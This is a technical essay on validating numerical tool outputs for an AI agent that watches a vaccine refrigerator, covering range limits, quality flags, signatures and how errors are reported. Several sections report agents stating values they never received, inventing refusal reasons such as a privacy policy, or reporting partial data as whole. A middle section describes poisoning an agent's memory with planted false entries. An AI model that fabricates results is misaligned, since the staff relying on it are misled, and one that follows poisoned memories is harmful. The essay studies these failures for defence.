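The odds of corruption after a pass are the odds beforehand times the miss rate, β, divided by one minus the false alarm rate, α. In a usable check α is close to zero, so a pass multiplies the odds by roughly β. In the example, the chance that a reading is wrong falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,665. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − β) / α, which is 800 here. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a rejection, and an agent whose instructions describe its readings as "validated" may well give a pass more weight than it deserves.

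The false alarms matter because they lead people to ignore alerts. At Meta, engineers originally got an alert when the share of non-missing values in a column dropped by more than 30%. Shankar and colleagues report that so many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method. Shankar's team then built a system that groups related columns and compares each day with several earlier ones. On Instagram's data, the share of its alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times the baseline's.

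Simply loosening the limits would also have reduced the false alarms, but more errors would have gone undetected. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes Google's system, which hundreds of product teams use to check several petabytes of data a day. Its basic checks include loose limits, such as a rule that an age cannot be negative. Shankar and colleagues consider such checks necessary, but add that most machine-learning pipelines already have some and still contain plenty of corrupt data.

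### The ozone hole

The most famous false alarm in a range check concerns the ozone layer. In the popular version, NASA's software threw out low satellite readings over Antarctica as errors, and nobody at NASA knew about the ozone hole until British scientists published their measurements in May 1985. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a different account. Bhartia and McPeters are both NASA scientists, and Bhartia presented the first satellite map of the hole.

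The popular version is right that the software flagged true readings. The software calculated total ozone from the satellite's ultraviolet measurements using 21 standard profiles, each a typical distribution of ozone by height. Their totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of how much ozone lies overhead. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, it flagged readings below 180 units. In September and October 1983, ozone over Antarctica fell so low that the software flagged a large part of the data.

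But the software kept the readings, and people at NASA noticed them. Because of a backlog, the team did not process the October 1983 data until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which showed about twice as much ozone, a normal amount.

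The ground station's measurements were wrong. According to RealClimate, the station's staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and they later withdrew the data. In October 1984 the station sent NASA new measurements, which matched the satellite's. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its results to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the date of the summary supports them. Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, also partly supports them. In an interview quoted in the comments under the RealClimate article, he said that NASA knew about the low values before May 1985, but he also complained that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data while nobody was looking.

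The limits were defensible, since they marked where the calculation stopped being reliable and nobody had seen readings below 200 units before 1983. The mistake would have been to treat a reading as false because it fell outside anything measured before. The sudden rise in flagged readings alerted the team, and a program that silently dropped each one would have concealed that rise. Similarly, a single reading of 46 °C from the refrigerator is probably an error, but readings of 46, 47 and 48 °C in a row could mean that the building is on fire.

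### Hard and soft limits

With only one pair of limits, the validator must treat 46 °C and −127 °C alike. Many monitoring programmes therefore use two pairs. A value outside the hard limits cannot be right, while a value outside the soft limits is unusual enough for someone to check. In the U.S. IOOS manual, a reading outside the sensor's range fails. A reading outside the operator's narrower range is labelled "suspect or of high interest", which covers both sensor faults and unusual sea conditions. A reading outside the seasonal range never fails, because conditions in some waters vary too much. *Quality Control*, from the Ocean Observatories Initiative (a network of research sensors), describes a similar scheme with the vendor's range as the hard limits.

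Schelter and colleagues show how to do the same with limits learned from past data. In their example, a program issues a warning if the number of records in a batch is more than three standard deviations from the past mean, and an error if it is more than four. If these numbers were normally distributed, about 0.27% of correct batches would trigger at least a warning and about 0.006% an error. Both rates would be higher for refrigerator temperatures, which are not normally distributed because each door opening adds a few warm readings.

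For the refrigerator, −55 and 125 °C are natural hard limits, and −20 and 45 °C are the soft ones. A reading of −127 °C is outside the hard limits, so someone should check the sensor, but nobody needs to investigate whether the vaccine is really that cold. A reading of 50 °C is outside only the soft limits and could be real if the refrigerator is in a van parked in the sun.

The limits also need updating. U.S. IOOS assigns this to the operators, who know the site. It expects some trial and error and requires them to publish the limits they use. Argo, an international programme of drifting ocean floats, logs such changes in its quality-control manual. The entry for 28 March 2003 records a new lower limit of 10.0 °C for the Mediterranean. If the check treated two similar readings differently, a user can look in the log to see whether the limit changed between them.

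Limits become outdated when nobody is responsible for them. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers at Meta were often responsible for columns that they had not created and could not sensibly set limits for. The clinic's limits could also become outdated. If staff move the probe to a freezer that runs at −25 °C, the validator will reject every correct reading until someone changes L. The person who approves the change should know both the equipment and the vaccine, and should first run the new limits on old readings, including those from real breakdowns. The agent can propose a change but should not be able to make one, because it could then change the range to fit a wrong conclusion that the refrigerator was fine.

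## What do data-quality and integrity flags add?

A range check uses only the number. If the validator receives 5.0 °C twice, both readings pass, even if the logger measured one of them a minute ago and copied the other from an old row because the sensor had stopped responding. When the logger's software writes each row, it can use a quality flag to record whether the value was measured or copied. A quality flag is a label attached to a value that records the result of earlier checks. Without the flag, neither the validator nor the agent can tell the two readings apart.

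### Flags in ocean science

Oceanographers share live measurements with people who did not collect them, so the measurements need labels that those people can interpret. The *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2020), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), sets out five flags for QARTOD, the programme behind the ocean-temperature limits in the U.S. IOOS manual. The refrigerator examples below are invented.

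| Flag | Meaning | Refrigerator example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass: adequate for use as preliminary data | 5.0 °C |
| 2 | Not evaluated | A reading that no program has tested yet |
| 3 | Suspect or of high interest | 50 °C, outside the soft limits |
| 4 | Fail | −127 °C, outside the hard limits |
| 9 | Missing | A placeholder for a reading that never arrived |

A true 12.0 °C gets flag 1, because the flag describes the measurement and not the state of the vaccine.

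Most readings go through several tests. Software can store each test's result as a secondary flag and the worst result as the primary flag, so one failed critical test gives the reading a primary flag of 4. An agent's tool can then check just the primary flag, and a technician repairing the sensor can look up which test failed.

As with the ozone readings, NOAA wants unusual values flagged, not deleted, because automatic deletion could remove a summer thunderstorm's winds from a record and leave a gap that looks like ordinary missing data.

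A spike test compares a reading with the ones before and after it, so the newest reading keeps flag 2 for that test until another arrives. The 09:00 refrigerator reading, for example, can't have its spike test until 09:30. Because the refrigerator agent always reads the newest row, it always gets the least-tested number. For this reason, NOAA advises users to look back at the flags of several earlier readings. It also wants operators to keep real-time flags permanently, even if a later analysis disagrees with them. A clinic would need those original flags to find out why its agent closed an alert.

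### Flags in industry

Factories and power plants often exchange measurements through OPC UA, a communication standard that attaches a 32-bit status code to each value. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode*, the first two bits give the severity. Good (00) means a program may use the value, Uncertain (01) means the value might not suit some purposes, and Bad (10) means no program may use it. The combination 11 is reserved, and programs should treat it as Bad. Every program that receives a value must check its status before using it.

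Other bits encode the reason. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* includes a Bad code for a failed sensor, and requires the server to send an empty value with any Bad status, so there is no number to misuse. If the server loses contact with the sensor, it can send the last good reading, but must mark it Uncertain. Other Uncertain codes cover simulated values, calibration faults and values that a person has overwritten. A separate bit marks a change in a value's meaning, such as new units. If a software update switched the clinic's logger from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the server would set that bit, and the agent's tool should then look up the unit again before using the number 41.

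When an operator disconnects an input and types in a value, the status is "Good_LocalOverride". A program that reads only the severity, which is the first two bits, will treat the typed number like a measurement.

A status of Good can also mean that nobody checked the value. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* requires a server that doesn't support status information to report Good for everything. Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation of a commercial data service that follows OPC UA, likewise treats a missing status code as Good. QARTOD has flag 2 for unchecked data but discourages its use, because its first rule is that every observation needs a quality descriptor. A developer who translates OPC UA codes into QARTOD flags should therefore find out what the server tests, and translate Good to 2 rather than 1 if it tests nothing.

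### Plausible, unaltered and genuine

Quality flags mostly concern whether a value is believable. Whether it was altered on its way to the agent and whether it came from the stated source are separate questions. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes data integrity, which means that the values have not changed, from source integrity, which concerns how trustworthy their origin is, and from "correctness integrity", which means that the information the values represent is accurate.

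Four kinds of integrity evidence are common.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The data have probably not changed by accident since the sender calculated it | Whether someone changed the data and recalculated the checksum |
| Signature | Someone with the secret key approved exactly these data | When they did so, unless the signature covers a trustworthy time |
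| Sequence number | Whether readings are missing, repeated or out of order | Whether the newest reading is recent |
| Timestamp | The age of the reading, if the clock is right | Whether anyone has altered the value or the time |

A checksum can detect the flipped bit that turned 12.0 °C into 4.0 °C, but which other errors it detects depends on the method. In Shirey's example, a single parity bit detects an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number. The DS18B20 uses a one-byte checksum with 256 possible values, so completely scrambled data would match it by chance about once in 256 times.

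A signature also protects against deliberate changes, because a person without the key cannot produce a valid one. Small devices often use a message authentication code (MAC) instead, which takes less computation and uses one key shared by sender and receiver. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* explains that such a code can authenticate the origin of data but does not provide "non-repudiation". Anyone who can check the code could also have created it, so the clinic could not use it to prove to an outsider that the logger, and not its own server, produced a reading.

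A message with a valid signature can still be old. Suppose someone records the signed 5.0 °C reading from Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. The signature still matches, so the receiver needs a sequence number or timestamp to detect the repeat. The signature must cover these too, or whoever resends the reading could change them.

Sequence numbers show how many readings are missing from the night when the logger lost its connection, but only once a later reading arrives. If the 02:00 reading was number 412 and the next to arrive is number 427, fourteen readings are missing. If number 427 has not arrived by 09:00, the newest row is still number 412, and only its timestamp shows that it is seven hours old.

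The agent's tool also has to return the right timestamp. OPC UA provides a source timestamp and a server timestamp. In an example from the OPC Foundation, a device last sent a value three minutes ago because the value hasn't changed since, while the server refreshes its own timestamp every half second to show that the value is still current. When the connection fails, the server timestamp becomes the time the server last checked the connection. A tool that dropped the Uncertain status and returned this timestamp could report the 02:00 reading of 4.8 °C as a 09:00 reading.

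None of this evidence shows that the sensor measured correctly. If the sensor has drifted and reports 5.0 °C when the refrigerator is at 9.0 °C, the checksum still matches, the signature is valid, the sequence number is correct and the timestamp is fresh. The same applies to any error that occurs before the evidence is added. If the bit flips on the wire and the logger signs the resulting 4.0 °C, the signature is valid even though the number is wrong.

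### Signed but false memories

An experiment with text shows the same limit. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) gave an agent ten genuine memories about an invented company's policies, such as how much staff may spend without approval, then added false memories and asked questions on the same subjects. With no defence, false memories written directly into the database led the agent to the attacker's answer in 93–100% of the 15 scenarios. A filter that checked the content for forbidden keywords, odd text statistics and unusual meaning only lowered this to 87–100%.

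Signatures worked much better against the same entries. Whenever the agent stored a memory, a server calculated a MAC from its text, session and time, and the agent ignored any memory without a valid MAC. The success rate of unsigned entries fell to 0%, even for those written specifically to evade the filter. But the server also signed false memories that a legitimate user planted through the agent's normal route. With signatures as the only defence, these entries succeeded in 93 to 100% of scenarios.

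Those percentages come from a single run of 15 scenarios per attack type, so small differences between them mean little. The main difference between the signature and the filter follows from their design, because the signature depends on how an entry got into the memory, while the filter depends on the entry's content. A range check has the same weakness as the filter, since it can't distinguish a false value of 4.9 °C from a true one.

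Sharma needed a second defence for the signed entries. The agent retrieved 20 memories, answered the question five times using a random five of them each time, and chose the majority answer. If one of the 20 is false, each sample has a 25% chance of including it, and the chance that at least three of the five samples do is 10.4%. In 450 trials, the false answer won 8.0% of the time. The method takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it only works when a large majority of the memories are genuine. With ten genuine memories and three false ones, the false answer won 92.7% of the time. The refrigerator can't use this method because it has only one sensor.

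### Missing readings in an average

Flags are easiest to lose when a tool combines several readings. Suppose the agent asks for the average of the last four temperature readings, and one is missing. Many older data formats mark a missing value with an impossible number such as −9999, while poorly written software may store a 0. If the tool's query ignores the flags, it includes that number in the average as if it were a real temperature.

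| How the tool treats the missing reading | Average with 5, 5 and 6 °C | Average with 9, 9 and 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| As −9999 | −2495.75 °C | −2492.75 °C |
| As 0 | 4.0 °C | 7.0 °C |
| Leaves it out | 5.33 °C | 9.33 °C |

The validator rejects both averages in the top row. It accepts 4.0 °C, which is wrong, but the error would not change what the agent does. It also accepts 7.0 °C, which is worse because the refrigerator is too warm and the false zero has lowered its average into the target range.

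An impossible code such as −9999 is safer than a zero only when the average covers few readings. If the refrigerator stays at 5 °C, one −9999 among a week's 336 readings brings the average to −24.8 °C, which the validator rejects. Among a 30-day month's 1,440 readings, it brings the average to −1.9 °C, which the validator accepts and which wrongly suggests that the vaccine froze.

### Carrying flags through a query

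The remedy is to leave out the bad readings and say so. The Average function in the OPC Foundation's *5.4 Aggregate details* averages only the Good values, so it returns 5.33 °C in the example. It also assigns the result a status. Under the default settings, which the OPC Foundation lists separately, an average is Good only if all its inputs are Good and Bad only if all of them are Bad, so three Good readings and one Bad one give an Uncertain average. Operators can change these thresholds. If the clinic required only 75% Good data, the same 5.33 °C would count as Good.

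Because a status can depend on such settings, the tool should also return the worst flag among the inputs, which it has to find before it discards any readings. Cognite's service, for example, returns only Good data points by default, so a tool that averages what it receives would get three Good readings and no sign that a fourth existed.

The worst flag is a poor summary of a long period, however. If a check wrongly flags 0.05% of correct readings, each independently, about half of all months will contain at least one flagged reading even when the sensor is perfect. The agent needs to know how many readings were flagged.

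The tool should compare the number of valid readings with the number it expected. Suppose a power cut stops both the refrigerator and the logger for seven hours, so 14 of the day's 48 readings are missing. The average of the other 34 may look normal, and all 34 may be correctly flagged Good, but the average leaves out the hours when the refrigerator was warming up. The agent can detect this gap only by comparing 34 with 48. The tool should take the 48 from the measurement schedule, because a logger without power doesn't write placeholder rows.

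The age of the oldest input matters most when a tool combines the latest readings from several devices. If the agent asks at 09:00 which of three refrigerators is warmest, and the newest reading from refrigerator 3 dates from 02:00, the answer depends on a reading that is seven hours old. If the tool labels its answer with the time of the query, the agent cannot tell this from the label.

For the four readings above, a tool that follows these rules could return "average 5.33 °C, 3 of 4 readings valid, worst flag 9 (missing), oldest reading 07:30". If the tool treated the missing reading as zero and returned only "4.0", the agent could not tell whether the refrigerator was really at 4.0 °C, a bit had flipped in a reading of 12.0 °C, or the tool had averaged in a zero, and the agent would need to respond differently in each case. A model may ignore the flags in the longer output, but the validator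 can read them and act on them before the model receives anything.

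## What should happen to a value that fails the check?

After testing a number, the validator can give the model the number itself, the number with a warning, a substitute, or an error message. The pseudocode below for the refrigerator returns an error without the number whenever a test fails.

```
validate(output, now):
    write the raw output to a log the agent cannot read

    x = output.value, parsed as a number
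    if parsing fails, or x is NaN or infinite:
        return error "no valid number"

    if output.unit is °F:  x = (x − 32) × 5/9
    else if output.unit is not °C:
        return error "unknown unit"

    if x < −55 or x > 125:
        return error "outside measuring range"

    if output.flag is 4 (fail) or 9 (missing):
        return error "bad quality flag"

    if output.time is missing, in the future,
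       or more than 45 minutes before now:
        return error "no recent reading"

    if x < −20 or x > 45, or output.flag is 3 (suspect):
        send x to staff
        return error "implausible reading"

    return {status: ok, value: x, unit: °C,
            time: output.time, flag: output.flag}
```

NaN ("not a number") is a special value that programs produce from calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so without its own test it would pass the checks for values below −20 and above 45. The unit test relies on the logger's labels. It rejects a 41 with no unit but accepts a Fahrenheit reading of 41 wrongly labelled °C. Readings with flag 2 (not evaluated) have to pass because the newest reading is always still waiting for its spike test. The 45-minute limit allows a half-hourly reading to arrive a little late.

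The last line returns a typed record, which is a set of named fields that each hold a fixed kind of data. Suppose four readings arrive on time and in Celsius, and none is flagged as bad.

| Reading | Result | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| −127 °C | Fails the measuring range | "outside measuring range", no number |
| 85 °C | Fails the plausible range | "implausible reading", no number; staff receive the 85 |
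| 12 °C | Passes | 12.0 °C with unit, time and flag; the agent raises an alert |
| 5 °C | Passes | 5.0 °C with unit, time and flag; the agent logs it |

### What an output schema can enforce

A developer can put some of these tests into the tool's schema. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026) allows a tool to have an output schema. If it does, the server must return structured results that conform to the schema, and client programs should check that they do. The specification's example declares a temperature as a number, with the description "Temperature in celsius", but sets no limits, so a value of −127 would conform.

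JSON Schema, the language of these schemas, does have keywords for limits. The refrigerator's tool could declare its value and unit like this:

```
"value": {"type": "number", "minimum": -20, "maximum": 45},
"unit":  {"const": "°C"}
```

Both −127 and 85 would then violate the schema, as would any reading labelled °F. Developers may not think of using limits this way. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, a security guide for agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends value ranges for the arguments an agent sends to a tool. For outputs, it mostly recommends removing sensitive details and limiting the size.

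The rest of the algorithm needs ordinary code. A schema can require a timestamp but not a recent one, because it has no access to the current time. It also can only pass or fail a value, whereas the validator sends an 85 to staff and a −127 only to the log. Before the July version, Model Context Protocol required a structured result to be an object with named fields. It now allows any JSON value, including a bare 5.0 with no place for a unit or time.

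In the official Python toolkit for Model Context Protocol, a tool call fails if its result doesn't match the tool's schema, according to the toolkit's guide, *Structured Output*. The toolkit derives the schema from the return type in the tool's code and checks every result before it leaves the server. In the guide's example, a weather service stops sending the humidity. The model gets an error with the name of the tool, but only the server's log contains the name of the missing field. A programmer can switch the check off with one setting. Returning an object whose class has no type hints also switches it off, without any warning.

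The model reads only the text part of a tool result, and the structured part is for the harness. If a developer writes the two parts separately, the harness could approve a structured value of 5.0 while the model reads 85 in the text. The harness can avoid this by generating the model's text from the record it has just validated.

### Warn the agent or withhold the number?

Passing the number on with a warning preserves information, which is useful when the check itself may be wrong, but models often give warnings little weight. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels when selecting information. The models adopted 75.4% of the false answers with no label, 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with the label "High". Every model adopted fewer false answers under "Low" than with no label, but a drop of five percentage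 points is small for a label that marks the result as unreliable. However, the labels came with no explanation, and the results were text, not measurements.

Dip and colleagues compared warning and withholding, using the same check for both. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, while the service silently misapplied part of the request. The harness tested each count with extra queries. For example, if 4 of a health service's 57 refrigerators are above 8 °C, the number above 8 °C and the number not above 8 °C must add up to 57. A service that ignores the condition returns 57 both times, so the sum is 114.

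| What the harness did when a count failed | Wrong answers, faulty service | Correct answers, working service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent, whose prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

These are averages over seven open models. The warnings did affect the models' output. Stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but their share still ranged from 0 to 59% across models. When the value was withheld, the share was at most 4% for every model.

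Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of GPT-5.6. A warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for the version called Sol, but another version, Luna, gave slightly more wrong answers with the warning than without it (63.2% against 59.0%). Withholding the value kept wrong answers to 1.4% or less for all three versions.

In another variant, the harness rejected a count that failed the check as a final answer but left it visible in the context. The open models gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time on average, and one did so 24.8% of the time, because agents kept sending new queries until another number passed. The rejected number should therefore be kept where the agent can't read it, which is why the validator's log is separate.

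When a failed value is withheld, the agent mostly says it doesn't know. With the faulty service, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined". For the vaccine, "temperature unknown" is much better than a false 4.0 °C, provided someone then checks the temperature.

Applying this result to range checks is an inference, since nobody appears to have published the same comparison for upper and lower numerical limits. The main difference is certainty. When the two counts add up to 114, something is definitely wrong with the service, and −127 °C from a DS18B20 is just as clear. But 50 °C could be true. Dip and colleagues' system withholds a value only if the failed check has an estimated false alarm rate of 1% or less, and otherwise warns. The estimate is

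α = 1 / (n + 2)

where n is the number of correct examples on which the check has held. After 98 good readings, or about two days, the refrigerator's limits would meet the 1% threshold. Those readings would all come from a working refrigerator, though, so the formula would say nothing about how often the limits reject true readings from a broken one. In a small test with uncertain checks of this kind, agents completed 32.1% of tasks when the harness withheld values and 33.5% when it warned, so neither response had a clear advantage.

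The clinic can avoid the dilemma by withholding the 50 °C reading from the agent and showing it to the staff. The agent then can't base its reasoning on a false number, and the staff can open the refrigerator to check.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) comes closest to testing range checks in agents. The paper's program learned rules from fault-free runs, and one kind of rule set a lower limit. If a field was a number in at least three samples and always above zero, a later value of zero or less, such as a negative price, broke the rule. The agent still saw the value, along with a warning that named the broken rule and listed other tools it could use. Across four models, agents completed 28.1% of the faulty tasks with these warnings and 10.9% without them. The lower limit was only one of several kinds of rule, so the whole gain can't be attributed to it.

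In separate tests, the gain disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the warning, and returned when they restored it. Adding more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. Naming a working alternative therefore seems more useful than describing the problem better. If the clinic has a second thermometer, the error should name the tool that reads it. The validator then has to check the second thermometer's reading too, and the record should name the substitute sensor, because two thermometers in different parts of a refrigerator can show different temperatures and both be correct.

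### What the agent should see instead

Kraishan found that agents notice explicit errors far more often than silent ones, so a withheld number should look like an error, not an unusual success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that returned nothing usable, in fictional systems for banking, medical results, sensors and other purposes. They counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value the output didn't support, or refused for an invented reason such as a privacy policy.

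In one experiment, none of the responses under the main prompt were dishonest when the tool returned the status "error", but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value replaced by the word REDACTED. The rate was 23.3% for unreadable characters and 18.6% for outdated or unavailable values. A validator that wrote "removed" in the temperature field of a successful reply would recreate the REDACTED case, the worst of these. In the Model Context Protocol, the safer reply sets isError to true and contains no temperature.

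The prompt can help too. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and explained when to use each, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructions that only told the model to verify the output reduced them to between 4.5% and 6.5%. As in Dip and colleagues' experiment, the model did better when the prompt gave it an acceptable way to report that it had no value. The refrigerator agent's prompt should likewise state that "no valid reading" is a proper log entry.

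An error message still doesn't guarantee an honest answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents longer tasks involving files, databases and web requests. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs, but in 15.3% they asserted something false or unsupported. They did so in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

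A validator that silently drops a failed value from a list gives the agent partial data. If the tool returns a day's 48 readings and the validator drops one of 85 °C, the agent needs to know that it has 47 of the 48 readings and when the missing one was due.

The harness should also keep error text out of the fields that normally hold results. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied failures in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu considers the most dangerous failures to be those where the model turned an error into fluent, plausible content for the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people reading its output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, so a clinic should still have someone look at the agent's log from time to time.

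### Clipping, filling in and automatic repair

Some programs clip out-of-range numbers, replacing them with the nearest limit. With the refrigerator at 5.0 °C, the sensor's power-up value of 85 would become 45, which is inside the plausible range. It would pass every later range check, and the agent would report that the vaccine had reached 45 °C. A technician might recognize 85 as the power-up value, but would be unlikely to spot the error after it had been changed to 45. Clipping would also turn −127 into −20, and staff could discard good vaccine because they thought it had frozen.

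Clipping is reasonable when the excess is a small measurement error, as with a humidity of 101% in fog, because the true value is probably close to the limit. Clipping a reading of 85 °C from a cold refrigerator would produce a number unrelated to the actual temperature.

Filling the gap with the last good reading makes the refrigerator appear perfectly stable for as long as the sensor is dead. A value estimated from the good readings on either side of the gap may be acceptable in a monthly graph that marks it as an estimate, but it should never be used to decide whether to raise an alert.

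A harness can also try to work out the right value with a different method. Dip and colleagues built a repair function that does this for their counting tasks, and it recovered many true counts when the faults were ones they had designed it for. They then wrote six new types of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 41 | 53 | 122 |
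| Repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Repair nearly doubled the number of correct counts, but also the number of wrong ones. It marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

### Trying again

Whether a second attempt helps depends on the fault. If the microprocessor read 85 °C just after the sensor powered up, a new measurement takes under a second and will probably be right. If the 85 is already stored in a database, fetching the same row again will return the same value. If the logger's software doesn't divide by 16, new measurements won't help.

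Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and used the second result. When a fault affected only one call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% under the researchers' own system, which repeated only calls that failed a check. On the counting tasks, where the fault persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong, about the same as with no protection. Repeating every call also repeated bookings, payments and messages, on average 2.36 times per run, so a harness should repeat only calls that read data.

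Retrying until a value passes is a mistake even when the calls are harmless. If a broken sensor returns evenly spread random values, about 36% pass, but the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83%. After a rejection, the harness should take two new measurements and accept them only if both pass and they agree to within, say, half a degree. It can then log the event without alerting anyone.

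Sometimes a check fails only after the model has used the number. For example, the agent may have closed an alert before the spike test runs. Adding a correction leaves the wrong conclusion in the context. A harness can instead roll back by deleting everything from the bad reading onwards and letting the model continue from the point before it.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured the effect of rolling back 55 runs that had gone wrong. The program returned each run to its last fact-gathering step and tried several messages.

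| After rolling back | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Run again, no message | 16% |
| Name the check that failed | 45% |
| Ask for a re-check | 36% |
| Describe the error, including the values | 36% |
| Tell the agent to use the calculator | 28% |

After correction for testing several messages, only the message naming the failed check was clearly better than rerunning without a message. Supplying the values did not improve the recovery rate further, even though about half of those messages contained the correct total. For the clinic, a message such as "the 09:00 reading failed the spike test" should be enough, and it keeps the bad number out of the context. Rolling back changes only the model's text, so the harness still has to reopen the alert.

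The checks behind these repairs mainly compared the agent's final total with the numbers its tools had returned, and confirmed that it had made all the required calls. Dubey tested tool outputs separately, using a check called a tool contract. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the corruption. But the contract tests only whether an output has a shape that the tool can return. An 85 has the same shape as a 5, so these results don't show how well numerical limits would work. When a run breaks a tool contract, Dubey's system escalates the problem instead of attempting a repair, since a broken tool would probably return the same broken output again.

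### When to stop

If two new measurements don't produce a reading the agent can accept, it has no current temperature. Whether it can carry on depends on what it needed the number for. It can still calculate a weekly average without one reading, as long as it reports that it used 335 of 336. But if the agent raised an alert at 08:00 and the 09:00 reading fails the check, the alert has to stay open until an accepted reading shows that the refrigerator has recovered, because a missing reading is not evidence that the temperature is normal.

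If no alert is open, the agent might tolerate one missing reading and call staff after the second. The clinic should base the number of missing readings it allows on how quickly its refrigerator warms up without power, rather than on how often its sensor fails. The harness should count missed readings and call staff, since these tasks need no judgement and a model may fail to do them. The message to staff should include the rejected value, the test it failed, and the time and value of the last accepted reading.

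Some systems continue after a failed check but place less trust in the result. HOMEPOT's *Trust & Validation Gates* describes an assistant that answers technicians' questions about the condition of computer systems. Before a question reaches the model, a program tests the data in stages. One stage checks that processor, memory and disk use lie between 0 and 100%, that the newest data are no more than 300 seconds old, and that there are no long gaps. If the data fail, the model may still answer, but the dashboard marks the answer as non-actionable and caps its trust score at 0.5. The program also leaves out its failure predictions, because they would be based on the same bad data. If the database's structure doesn't match the one the software is designed for, the assistant may report only raw status.

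HOMEPOT is only an illustration, since its documentation gives no results. Its developers have not yet calibrated the trust scores against real data, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers are right. The design suits a technician who reads the warning and decides what to do. It would suit the refrigerator agent less well, because that agent can close an alert at night when nobody is watching the dashboard.

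An agent can also stop too often and leave too many tasks unanswered. Dip and colleagues calculated what would happen if a quarter of the calls were faulty. An agent with no protection would answer 90% of tasks, with 24.6% of its answers wrong. Withholding would cut the wrong answers to 3.3%, but the agent would answer only 67% of tasks. In the clinic, someone may have to go to the refrigerator for each unanswered reading.

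AWS recommends logging each validation failure and setting an alarm on the failure rate. For the refrigerator, a sudden rise could mean a failing sensor, limits that staff didn't update after moving the probe, or a real fire. Someone could also trigger rejections on purpose to keep readings from the agent. The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, so a person has to investigate.

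## Which errors stay inside the range?

A rejection alerts someone to a problem, but the validator does not reject an in-range error, which is a wrong value inside the plausible range. It returns the value with the status "ok", a unit and a recent timestamp, as it would a correct value.

| Error | What is true | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias | 8.4 °C | 7.9 °C, from a sensor that always reads 0.5 °C low |
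| Slow drift | 9.0 °C | 7.0 °C, from a sensor that has lost 0.01 °C a day for 200 days |
| Stuck sensor | 12.0 °C | 5.0 °C, for the twentieth time in a row |
| Stale reading | 9.5 °C now | 4.8 °C, measured seven hours ago |
| Wrong unit | A patient weighs 150 lb (68 kg) | 150 kg |
| Wrong entity | 11.6 °C in refrigerator 3 | 4.6 °C, from refrigerator 2 |
| Wrong denominator or filter | 6 of 24 readings were too warm (25%) | 12.5%, because the tool divided by 48 |
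| Correct answer to a wrong query | The highest temperature since yesterday evening was 11.0 °C | 6.1 °C, the highest since midnight |

### Faulty sensors and wrong units

A bias of half a degree is within the tolerance of a working sensor. Maxim Integrated gives ±0.5 °C as a three-sigma limit, so if the errors are normally distributed, about 3 in 1,000 are larger. Averaging a day's 48 readings cancels most random noise of half a degree, but it doesn't remove a bias, because if every reading is 0.5 °C low, the average is too.

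Drift is a bias that grows over time. Suppose a damaged sensor sits in a refrigerator at a steady 5 °C and reads 0.01 °C lower each day. Its readings would take 2,500 days, almost seven years, to fall below the validator's lower limit of −20 °C. They would fall below 2 °C after 300 days, and the agent would report that the vaccine was too cold. If staff turned the thermostat up until the reading was back at 5 °C, the vaccine would really be at 8 °C. A healthy DS18B20 should drift far less, since Maxim Integrated lists a drift of ±0.2 °C after 1,000 hours at 125 °C.

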